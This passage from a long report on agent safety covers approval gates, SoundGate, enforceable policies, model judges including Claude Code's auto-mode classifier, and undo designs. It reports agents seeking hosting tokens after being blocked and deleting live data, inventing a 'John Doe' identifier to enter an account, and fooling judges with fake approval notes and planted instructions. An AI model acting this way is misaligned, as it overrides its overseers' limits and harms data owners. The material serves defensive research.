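Complete mediation therefore also has to cover the hosting account. The engineer could give the agent a login that reads the old table and writes to the new one, let only the gate drop tables, and keep every hosting token off the machine where the agent runs. The nightly backup would go to a separate account in which neither the agent nor the gate can delete anything. If the agent's password were then rejected at 1 a.m. and it looked for another, it would find nothing useful, and the migration would be late.

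The engineer would also have to search that machine for credentials before each unattended run, because people leave them in odd places. Crane knew that the token existed, but he thought it was harmless. A list of tokens therefore also needs to record what each one can do, preferably confirmed by testing.

### Counting incidents

None of this shows how often agents delete live data. Simon Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found 698 cases of AI systems acting covertly, deceptively or without being asked between October 2025 and March 2026. Most of these may not have involved deletion, and the count doesn't include the total number of runs. Six losses would be alarming in six thousand unattended runs with access to live data but negligible in six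 billion. The number of cases can also rise just because more people are using agents.

The collection also can't show that people delete live data less often than agents do. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion, and no AI agent was involved. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that, without a backup at another company, the fund would have lost all the data it stored on Google Cloud. A fair comparison would need people and agents to do the same tasks with the same access, and would have to include incidents that nobody posted about.

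Public collections of incidents depend on what reporters choose to cover. The OECD's monitor gathers its entries automatically from news stories and labels its PocketOS summary as AI-generated. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), on the OpenClaw case, relies on a single news article, which is based on Yue's posts. Several entries about one event can therefore all depend on one person's account. An agent that apologises is also more newsworthy than a script with a typing error. Almost nobody reports a deletion that a gate blocked, or a company that left a token with full permissions on a laptop for years and lost nothing. Controlled tests can fill part of this gap, because the researchers know how many dangerous actions they attempted and how many got through.

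## Whether approval gates hold: a test of six agent frameworks

In at least three of those losses, the agent could act without anyone's approval, so an obvious remedy is to make agents ask first. For that step, most developers rely on a framework, a software library that runs the model, calls its tools and tracks the work. Many frameworks come with an approval prompt, a cancel command or a time limit. In July 2026 Khan tested whether these controls stop agents from acting.

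No framework formally promises a complete stop, but Khan argues that the controls' names and documentation lead operators to expect one. LangGraph's documentation, for instance, describes pausing the execution of the whole workflow. Khan turned the expectation into four clauses:

1. While the agent waits for approval, none of the actions that need approval takes effect.
2. An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
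3. When the agent resumes after a pause, nothing takes effect twice.
4. Once the framework reports that a run has stopped, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect when it reaches its commit point. An agent that waited forever would satisfy all four clauses.

### Tests without a model

A framework handles a pause with ordinary program code, so Khan could test it without a language model. For each clause, Khan wrote the smallest program that could break it. Khan replaced the tools with simple functions that each added a line to a log where a real tool would have sent an email or taken a payment. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a violation, and every result was the same in at least three computing environments.

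| Framework | During the pause, and after a rejection | On resuming | After cancelling | After a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Broken | Broken | Broken for some tools | Broken |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Broken | Held | Broken for some tools | Held |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Broken | Held | Broken for some tools | Broken |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Broken | Held | Broken for some tools | Held |
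| CrewAI | No gate to test | Not tested | Broken for some tools | Action lands late, then the error appears |
| LangGraph.js | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

Five of the six frameworks let an action through during the approval pause. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for a person's comments only after a tool has run, so it has no such pause to test.

### One branch waits while another acts

A single model reply can contain several action requests, and a framework can run several branches of a workflow at once. The approval gate suspends only its own branch. If the migration agent submits a request to drop the old table and starts the invoice run from the new one in the same step, the invoice run can continue while the drop waits for approval.

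| Time | Branch with the approval gate | Parallel branch |
|---|---|---|
| 3:00:00 | The framework asks the engineer to approve the drop | The invoice run starts |
| 3:00:01 | Waits | The invoices go out |
| 7:30:00 | The engineer sees that the phone numbers are missing and rejects the drop | Nothing is left to stop |

The old table survives, but the invoices still go out, which will surprise an engineer who thought the whole run was waiting. Answering faster would not have helped. In a demonstration on LangGraph, the parallel branch sent a real web request 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection arrived. Khan also varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the action went through every time.

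Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph to see whether the fault depended on the particular test programs. All 577 actions on parallel branches in the same step as the gate took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions after the gate on its own branch did, nor did any of the 331 actions in later steps on other branches.

The gate therefore does hold back whatever follows it. The framework arguably did what its developer wrote, since nobody had put the invoices behind the gate. Khan answers that someone who requires approval for a refund expects the refund to wait, and is not thinking about how the framework schedules its branches. That seems fair as a complaint about misleading controls, but a developer who knows about the fault can avoid much of it by placing the approval directly before each action that needs it.

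### Actions that happen twice or late

Some frameworks duplicate actions because of how they resume after a pause. LangGraph saves its progress between steps, and after a pause it runs the interrupted step again from the beginning. If a step charges a customer's card and then asks for approval to ship the goods, approving the shipment charges the card again. LangGraph's documentation mentions this behaviour. The three frameworks that passed this test keep a record of completed work and don't repeat it.

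Actions after a cancellation come from tools that run on a separate thread. The cancel command stops only the code waiting for the tool, so the operator sees that the run has ended while the thread keeps running and sends the email. In Python, a tool written to give up control at intervals can be stopped, but JavaScript has no way to interrupt the equivalent code, so LangGraph.js failed with these tools too.

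A time limit can fail in the same way, although the frameworks differ more in how they handle it. The OpenAI kit rejects a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt. CrewAI makes the caller wait past the deadline until the action finishes, and only then reports that time ran out. This strictly satisfies the fourth clause, but it is little use to someone who set the limit to prevent the action.

Other software has similar problems. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 decisions that the program around a model has to make and checks a desktop program that Joshi built against them. One item requires that no new tool or request start after a stop, and Joshi's program failed at least part of that requirement.

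### How often it happens

The main fault can occur only when the model asks for the action that needs approval and something else in the same reply. Khan wrote ten tasks and gave each to five models 100 times. GPT-4o did this in 14 per cent of runs overall and in 75 per cent of runs on one clean-up task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in 4 per cent of runs overall.

The other three models scored close to zero, but Khan doubted those results. All five models had been accessed through one shared service, and through it these three never combined even two harmless lookups in 90 trials. When accessed in other ways, Llama scored 8 per cent, a newer Gemini model scored 2 per cent, and a newer DeepSeek model stayed at zero.

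Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks that had caused the most trouble. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the action leaked, meaning it took effect during the approval pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these leaks, Llama for 56 and Claude for 26. Every risky plan led to a leak, as the earlier tests had made almost certain. The new information is how often models produce such plans on tasks chosen to provoke them.

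The risky plan hardly appeared on tasks that Khan had not written. In 431 turns of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, GPT-4o and Claude made 71 requests that included an action needing approval, and none of them also included a harmless lookup. The models usually gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. GPT-4o asked for two or more changes together in nine of its 52 requests that needed approval, but Claude never did.

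This behavior depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two separate effects, such as deploying a program and telling the team, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. Models also took the risky route more often in some experiments where Khan planted hostile instructions in what they read.

Nobody has measured how often this happens in working deployments, and several of these models are now old. Khan found thirteen public reports of related failures, including duplicated work and cancelled runs that kept running. None describes an action taking effect while somebody was deciding whether to allow it, but users might not notice, since a person who rejects an action seldom checks whether it happened.

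### A gate outside the framework

Developers could move to an engine such as Temporal, which records every completed step so that a restarted job doesn't repeat it. In Khan's tests, this prevented the duplicates, but a parallel branch could still act during the pause, and some tools still acted after a cancellation or timeout. These results are consistent with Temporal's documentation.

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a separate program that every tool must ask before it acts. Each request names the run, gives the action a key and states whether the action needs approval. The rules are short:

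```
On a request to perform an action:
  if  its run has been cancelled            refuse
  if  the gate has already released it      refuse as a duplicate
  if  a person has rejected it              refuse
  if  it needs approval                     hold it until a person decides
  otherwise                                 release it
```

The framework can still run its branches in any order, but a tool does nothing until it receives a release. If a thread survives a cancellation and then requests a release, the gate refuses it, a rule Khan calls a fence. The gate can't recall an action it has already released, and it holds only actions that somebody has marked as needing approval. In the migration, it would hold the invoices only if the engineer had marked them.

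The key has to stay the same when a framework repeats a step, as "charge for order 512" would. If the framework generates a new key on each attempt, the gate treats the repeat as a new action and the customer pays twice. If two different actions share a key, the gate blocks the second, but someone will notice that error.

With SoundGate in place, none of the violations recurred in any of the six frameworks, and the 1,200 live runs produced no leaks. Khan also ran twenty τ-bench episodes in which the gate approved every change immediately. All twenty changes went through, and the gate delayed each by about a millisecond in an episode lasting over half a minute.

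A request to the gate typically takes 53 microseconds. If the gate also writes each decision to disk so that the records survive a crash, the delay is closer to ten milliseconds. Both delays are negligible compared with the time a person needs to answer.

### What Khan proved and what Khan tested

The formal proofs cover a mathematical model of the gate's rules. The first, done with the verification tool Verus, shows that requests handled one at a time can't break the rules. For the second, a model checker searched every order of events for up to four runs with three actions each, about 75 million states, and found no violation. A third proof extends this result to any number of runs and actions.

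Khan tested the actual program, which is written in Rust, against the model. The two produced identical results on 12 million random operations. Another tool tried every possible ordering of two competing threads in the Rust code. This is good evidence that the program is correct, but not proof, and Khan still takes the network software, the disk and Rust's standard library on trust.

The work also found two bugs. Random testing found that, in an early version, a tool could resubmit a held action, this time marked as not needing approval. The gate released it, then released it again when the person's approval arrived. The model checker found that a late rejection could be recorded against an action already released. Like Morley's route-locking flaws, both bugs involved a second message about something the system had already dealt with.

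An approval gate works only if every action that can change something passes through it, a property called complete mediation. The code that routes a tool's calls through the gate is only 22 lines of Python, but a developer has to find every tool that can change anything, and a forgotten tool bypasses the gate silently. Khan therefore also tested Linux kernel rules that block a tool's process from reaching anything on the network except the gate. Under these rules, a forgotten tool that needs the network fails with an error on first use. Such a rule would probably have blocked the command at PocketOS, where the agent sent its own web request to the hosting company. Changes to local files need a separate restriction.

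### What the person approving adds

SoundGate enforces a person's decision whether or not the decision is good. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence that they review prompts carelessly, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent.

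The same article describes a better test, in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a practice environment. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after fifty or more prompts.

The testers had less at risk than people working on their own systems, so the true figures may be better. Anthropic was also arguing for letting a model approve most actions instead, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

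Many users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic found that about 48 per cent of active command-line users had set rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had auto-approved actions, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" does not show what the script will do.

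Carelessness doesn't seem to explain all of this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved some type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, though heavy users of agents may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approvals as a preference, since they may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

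People do push back on larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents before starting work. Some of those plans may be worse than the average command, but plans are also easier to judge, and users have far fewer of them to review.

A company can test whether its own approval process is effective. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long reviewers take and how often they change or reject a proposal. A reviewer who approves every request within two seconds adds little besides delay. The paper also suggests planting incorrect proposals and blocking them before they take effect, much as Anthropic did.

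### When nobody answers

An agent that needs approval for every command can't work unattended overnight. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that the product's default prompts prevent a user from starting a large task and walking away. In the migration case, the engineer is asleep at 3 a.m., so the gate has to handle the request without an answer.

Most designs deny a request that no one answers. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), an unanswered request is denied after a fixed time, and the record doesn't attribute the denial to any individual. According to *exec approvals* in its documentation, OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's email, denies an action by default if it needs approval but can't show the request on anyone's screen. Users can choose a looser setting. SoundGate itself waits indefinitely, but Khan added a small program that rejects a held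 action after a deadline. The gate refused a valid approval that arrived after the deadline.

A gate can block one action without stopping the agent's other work. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) gives the agent a reference number for the pending request so that it can work on something else. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification, also holds any action that depends on a deferred one, while independent actions proceed. It limits the number of deferred actions and forbids them from going ahead just because time has run out.

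Ending the whole run is riskier. Claude Code's auto mode stops and asks a person after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when the agent runs with no screen attached, Claude Code shuts it down instead. A shutdown would be harmless while the migration agent was copying rows, but not between moving the website and moving billing.

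A late approval causes a different problem, because the database may have changed since the agent made its request. The *Agent-First Tool API* saves the exact request and resumes from that point after approval, but this only prevents the agent from changing the command. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, therefore has the gate evaluate the action again, with the approval as one more fact to consider rather than direct authorisation. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) also repeats every check before a held action resumes, so an approval has no effect if someone withdrew the agent's permission during the wait.

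The wrong person may also answer an approval request. Perez describes an agent that deleted its own files and gave its administrative rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. SoundGate can require each decision to carry a code calculated from a secret key, but the code helps only if the agent can't read the key.

For the migration, the gate should request approval before it locks the tables, because otherwise customers couldn't sign up until the engineer woke. If the comparison then fails, the gate should still block the drop, even if the engineer has approved it.

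The engineer could also approve the plan at six in the evening, on condition that the comparison passes. They would then read one plan while awake instead of sixty prompts while tired, and the gate could check the condition at 3 a.m. without anyone present. This works because a program can test whether every row matches. If the agent is about to email four thousand customers an apology, comparing tables won't show whether the wording is acceptable, so the email should probably wait until morning.

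## What a gate can decide: fixed rules and model judges

A program can check that two tables match, but it can't reliably judge whether an apology to customers is tactful. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which policies a gate can enforce, using an assistant that sends email and transfers money for its user. The assistant has three policies:

- Never email personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list.
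- Never transfer more than a set amount to one recipient in a day.
- Send nothing after the user revokes its access.

The gate can enforce the transfer cap with arithmetic alone. If the cap is $1,000 and the assistant has already sent the landlord $600 today, the gate refuses another $500. To do this, the gate has to keep a running total for each recipient and read a clock that the assistant can't change. The revocation policy is simpler, since the gate only needs to store whether the user has revoked access.

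The policy on personal data is harder to enforce. A program can check whether the recipient is on the approved list and recognise a card number by its format, but it will probably miss the personal data in "the tenant in flat 4 is back in hospital". The gate therefore needs a judge, usually a language model, to read the email, and the judge is sometimes wrong. A company could forbid all email to unapproved recipients instead, but then the assistant couldn't tell a stranger the opening hours.

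### The payment that must be confirmed later

Ray treats an agent's work as a sequence of actions and a policy *P* as the set of sequences it allows. Some sequences go wrong at a definite point. Once the assistant has sent the landlord $1,100 in a day, nothing it does later can bring the sequence back within the policy. Those first actions are called a bad prefix. A policy is a safety property if every forbidden sequence has a bad prefix:

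```
For every x not in P there is an n such that,
for every y, the sequence x1 ... xn y is not in P
```

Here *x* is an endless sequence of actions, x1 ... xn are its first *n* actions, and *y* is any continuation.

To enforce a policy, a gate must never let a bad prefix through, whatever the agent proposes. It must also never block or alter an action while the agent is keeping to the policy. Ray's main theorem covers any policy that allows at least one sequence. If Good(P) is the set of finite sequences that contain no bad prefix, then:

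```
A gate can enforce P  if and only if
P is a safety property  and  Good(P) is in RA[T; Π]
```

RA[T; Π] is the class of sets that can be recognised by a machine with a fixed number of states, a few stored values and some counters. *T* is the set of tests the machine can apply, such as comparing a total with a cap. *Π* is a list of yes-or-no facts that come from outside the machine, and the theorem assumes they are correct. The gate runs this machine on everything the agent has done so far and refuses any action that would complete a bad prefix.

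A gate that must decide at once can't enforce a policy that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. This policy is not a safety property, because the confirmation could still come however long a payment has gone unconfirmed, so there is never a bad prefix. If the gate allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and if the gate refuses, it may block an agent that would have confirmed. Software that could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived could enforce the policy.

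The database migration has a policy of the same form. Once the website moves to the new table, billing must eventually move too. No gate can guarantee that billing will move. An engineer can often replace such a policy with one about order that a gate can enforce, such as requiring confirmation before any payment.

Ray also shows that a language for writing rules can be too powerful to analyse. If the language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no program can always work out whether a set of rules forbids anything at all. Caps and revocation need only counters that go up and fixed limits to compare them with, and a program can always work this out for rules that use only those. Engineers who want to check rules before using them, as railways do, should probably accept the simpler language.

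### The judge's two errors

A judge typically scores each action, and the gate blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Plotting the two rates against each other at each threshold gives a curve. Ray uses a standard result in statistics to show that, for any given information, there is a curve that no rule or panel of judges limited to that information can beat.

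More information can improve the curve if the judge can use it. In one of Ray's tests, the same action appeared twice, once on the user's instruction and once on an instruction in text that a tool had returned. A judge with three billion parameters rated the second, unauthorised action as more dangerous 56 per cent of the time, little better than chance. A judge with seven billion did so 97 per cent of the time.

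In another test, 23 models scored 132 short instructions, 97 of them ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals. Ray repeatedly set a threshold using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. When the gate was allowed to miss at most 10 per cent of attacks, the version using Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent but blocked 78 per cent of the ordinary tasks. When the limit was 5 per cent, the gate blocked every instruction, whichever of the 23 models scored them.

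That last result probably reflects a shortage of data more than the quality of the judges, since each half contained only 17 or 18 attacks. By the usual formula for this method, even catching all 18 supports a limit no lower than 1/19, or 5.3 per cent.

Attackers can also write text to fool the judge. When Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven models. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training can't remove this weakness, because a model that tells commands from data only by reading the text can always be given text that imitates a command. They propose a fixed program that accepts only a finite list of action types and checks each action against the user's permissions. The program guarantees only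 that an action is authorised. An assistant that is allowed to send email can still send a harmful message, so the policy on personal data would still need a judge.

The curve describes a single decision, but a block can change what the agent does next. If a gate stops the old table from being dropped, one agent might report the problem and wait, while another might search the machine for a hosting token, as the agent at PocketOS did after a password failed. The judge's error rates could be the same in both cases.

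Ray measured this by running an agent with and without a gate on tasks that included planted attacks:

| | No gate | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | None | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks in 949 runs | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict judge stopped most of the attacks by blocking most of the agent's work. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, and five succeeded only with it. For the lenient gate, the counts were 29 and 22. If the paired runs differed only in the gate, blocking must have led the agent into some attacks it would otherwise have avoided. Replaying recordings of an agent that had no gate therefore can't show a gate's full effect. The same limit applies to Waghmare and Sufi's figures, because they applied their gating rules to recorded runs.

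### Four fixed gates

Blocking can also help an agent finish its task. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested fixed gates on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a newer version of the τ-bench customer-service benchmark. The airline's tools carry out any properly formed request, so an agent can cancel a ticket even if the written policy forbids it. In 78 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's failed tasks, the database was wrong and no tool had reported an error.

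The researchers wrote four short programs that read the database before a change and either allow it or refuse it with a reason. One checks whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, one checks baggage changes, one forbids changes to the number of passengers, and one requires the agent to read a record before altering it.

| Agent | Runs in each condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
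|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeated | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The GPT-5.2 result is less certain, because the researchers didn't repeat it and the true gain could be close to zero. The gates also made GPT-4o-mini more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed on all five attempts from 8 to 26 per cent.

Nearly all the gain came from the cancellation gate, whose 161 blocks in the researchers' audit were all correct. The baggage gate made 42 blocks, only two of them correct, which shows that a fixed rule can be applied consistently and still be wrong.

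One customer in the benchmark lies to get a cancellation. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without them did so at most once in 16, because the cancellation gate checks the booking rather than what the customer says. In another task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and never finished.

Gates did not improve success on the benchmark's retail tasks, where the shop's own tools already refuse forbidden changes. Success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent, which could be chance, though a mistake in one gate did block some corrected requests. The researchers also wrote and tested the airline rules on the same tasks, so the gain could be smaller on new ones. Their gates also fail open, allowing an action when the check itself fails, which would be a poor choice for an action like deleting a database table.

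### A verifier that blocked 94 per cent

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a study of model judges, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. In the main design, the same model plans each step, proposes an action and then, as a verifier, checks the proposal against the written policy. If the verifier rejects the action, the model can revise it. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal goes through anyway, though this happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs.

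The verifier for GPT-OSS-20B intercepted 94.1 per cent of non-compliant actions in the retail tasks. But the agents seldom achieved what the researchers call safe success, which means reaching the right result without breaking a rule.

| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Success, verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
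| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already near zero without the verifier, so this doesn't show that blocking ruins an agent's work. A rejection made little difference to whether the agent finished. Runs with a rejection and no other error succeeded 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 21.3 per cent for runs with neither. The clearest drawback was the extra computing, since planning and checking used two to nearly three times as many tokens, the pieces of text that models process.

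In most of the violations, the agent invented an identifier. In one run without a verifier, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The benchmark accepted this, and the agent completed the task in an account it had no right to open.

The verifier's 94 per cent catch rate apparently leaves out most violations of this kind. An audit found such violations in 93.7 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. If these were only the 6 per cent that the verifier missed, it would have made thousands more rejections than the researchers recorded in the whole study.

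The two studies are therefore less contradictory than they look. Reddy and colleagues used programs that read the database, while Sah and colleagues used a model that read text and probably shared the agent's blind spots. The scoring also differed. Reddy and colleagues checked only the final database, so they would have counted the John Doe run as a success. The two studies also used different models as agents.

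A fixed rule might catch the invented identifiers. Sah and colleagues suggest that a gate accept an identifier only if an earlier tool result contained it, but they didn't test this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls for an independent repeat of the 94 per cent finding because it rests on one study.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is an everyday example of a model judge. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it applies fixed rules first. A user's deny rules always apply, and reading a file or editing one inside the project usually needs no review. A second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews most other actions.

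The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also doesn't receive the commands' output, which keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching it directly.

In the database migration, the classifier would see neither the agent's note that the comparison had passed nor a query result showing that the phone numbers were missing. It would mainly judge whether the engineer had authorised the drop. The engineer had asked for the drop, so the classifier would probably allow it.

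The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Anything it flags goes to a slower second stage that reasons about the action. Anthropic published these error rates around the launch:

| | False blocks, 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses, 52 real cases of overreach | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
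| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false blocks by a factor of about twenty but more than doubles misses. The 17 per cent miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. In one case, it treated a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

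When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach, so a false block usually leads to only one more attempt. If the classifier gives no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. Repeated blocks used to end an unattended run, but now the agent carries on without running the blocked action. This avoids abandoning a job halfway, but also gives a faulty agent more chances to find an action that the classifier should block but misses.

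Users can set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier enforces them by rereading the conversation each time. If the software condenses a long conversation, the limit can disappear, as may have happened to Summer Yue's instruction about her email. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

Several later changes gave the classifier more information or reduced what it has to decide. Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public. By default, the classifier blocks a forced folder deletion if the folder's name is in a variable whose value it can't see. The classifier is also now designed never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets outside.

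Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, planted attacks in recordings of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the dangerous commands from its study of paid testers, who had approved most of them, and it blocked 89 per cent. But those commands were plainly dangerous, and the real cases of overreach were harder to judge.

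### How misses add up

If a judge misses each harmful action with probability β, independently of the others, the probability that it approves at least one of the *H* harmful actions an agent proposes is 1 − (1 − β)^*H*.

| Miss rate | 1 harmful proposal | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 17% | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| 5.7% | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

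Most of the actions an agent proposes are harmless. If an agent takes a thousand actions a night and on average one is harmful, a judge that misses 17 per cent of harmful actions has about a 16 per cent chance of letting at least one through each night, and an 82 per cent chance over ten nights. With a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, the same judge would also block about four harmless actions a night, several times the number of harmful ones it stopped.

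Real misses aren't independent. A judge that misreads one kind of consent will misread it again, so the misses may all fall in a few runs. On the other hand, an agent gets another chance to get past the judge each time it rewords a blocked command.

Claiming railway-grade safety requires a far lower miss rate. The strictest safety integrity level allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. If an agent proposes one harmful action an hour, the judge must miss fewer than one in 100 million of them. If the agent proposes one every thousand hours, or about every six weeks, the limit is one in 100,000.

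Testing could in principle support such a claim. If the true miss rate is *p*, the probability of *n* trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *p*, this probability must be at most 5 per cent, which takes about 3/*p* trials without a miss.

| Claimed miss rate, below | Trials needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
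| 1 in 100 million | About 300 million |

Every trial has to be a harmful action of the kind the gate will have to judge, and Anthropic had collected only 52 of those. The trials also have to be independent. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, made 720 attempts to hijack newer Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. The attempts consisted of 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If all 720 were independent, the result would support a success rate for attackers below 0.4 per cent, but 72 independent trials would support only a rate below about 4 per cent. Even without auto mode, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, so the test shows little about the classifier.

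Changing a judge's model also weakens earlier evidence of how well the judge works. Auto mode's classifier originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. A fixed rule has an advantage here because engineers can sometimes prove that a short program applies its rule correctly to every possible input. The proof wouldn't show that the rule itself was right, as the baggage gate illustrates.

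Government agencies have urged similar caution for industrial equipment. In December 2025, nine cyber security and law enforcement agencies from seven countries issued US cybersecurity agency CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that control physical machinery, such as power plants. The guidance covers language models and agents. In SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, Marcus Fowler, head of the security company Darktrace Federal, says it encourages caution about relying primarily on language models for safety decisions because they are unpredictable and hard to explain. The guidance also calls for staff training to prevent overreliance on AI.

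A model judge can still be useful in the migration gate if it can only add refusals. The fixed comparison would have to pass before any drop, and the judge could then block the drop. A false block would leave the old table in place until morning. The agent would still have to be denied access to the hosting tokens, since it might look for another way to finish the job after a refusal.

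## Making actions reversible: undo and delayed deletion

A gate's mistakes matter less if someone can still reverse them. If the system keeps the old customer table under another name, the table takes up some disk space, but the phone numbers are still there the morning after a wrong decision at 3 a.m. Designers can make an action reversible by pairing it with an undo or by delaying any destructive step.

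### Repairs that come with an undo

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a group of agents that repair cloud services without human help. One detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third tries to repair it, and a fourth undoes the repair if it makes matters worse. The agents work on Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across large numbers of machines.

The main safety rule, transactional no-regression, is that a failed repair must leave the system no worse than before. Chen and colleagues measure this with a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, breaches of service agreements and unhealthy machines. A complete outage has infinite severity. Each attempt has three steps:

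1. The repair agent records the state of the system and its severity.
2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity again. If the score is the same or lower, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent reverses all of them.

Severity can rise during an attempt. In one example, moving programs off a machine raises it from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and the changes stay. In another, the agent shuts down a service, installs a bad update and restarts it. Severity rises from 15 to 30, and undoing the changes returns it to 15.

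Chen and colleagues prove that severity between attempts never exceeds its starting level, since each attempt either ends with severity no higher than when it began or is undone. Severity can still rise during an attempt, however, and customers are affected until it comes back down. The severity score also misses any loss that doesn't trigger an alert. For example, if every program already used the new customer table, deleting the old one would leave severity unchanged, so the system would not undo the deletion.

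STRATUS has to refuse actions it cannot undo. Before each change, it puts the command and the earlier state of the affected resource on a stack, and the undo agent reverses the most recent change first. This method suits Kubernetes because engineers describe the state they want and Kubernetes works towards it, so the agent can often undo a change by resubmitting the old description. STRATUS moves files to a backup disk instead of deleting them. It blocks commands that delete a namespace, which can hold a whole application, and it blocks chained commands because nobody could check every combination.

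STRATUS lets only one agent change the system at a time, and its detection and diagnosis agents can only read it. This lock covers only STRATUS's own agents, so if an engineer edits the same service during a failed attempt, the undo may erase the edit. *POLAR* objects that STRATUS builds its undo from a record of what the agent did, so nobody can review the undo until the agent has acted.

### What undo added

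Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks that inject faults into a running practice system. All the agents in this table used GPT-4o:

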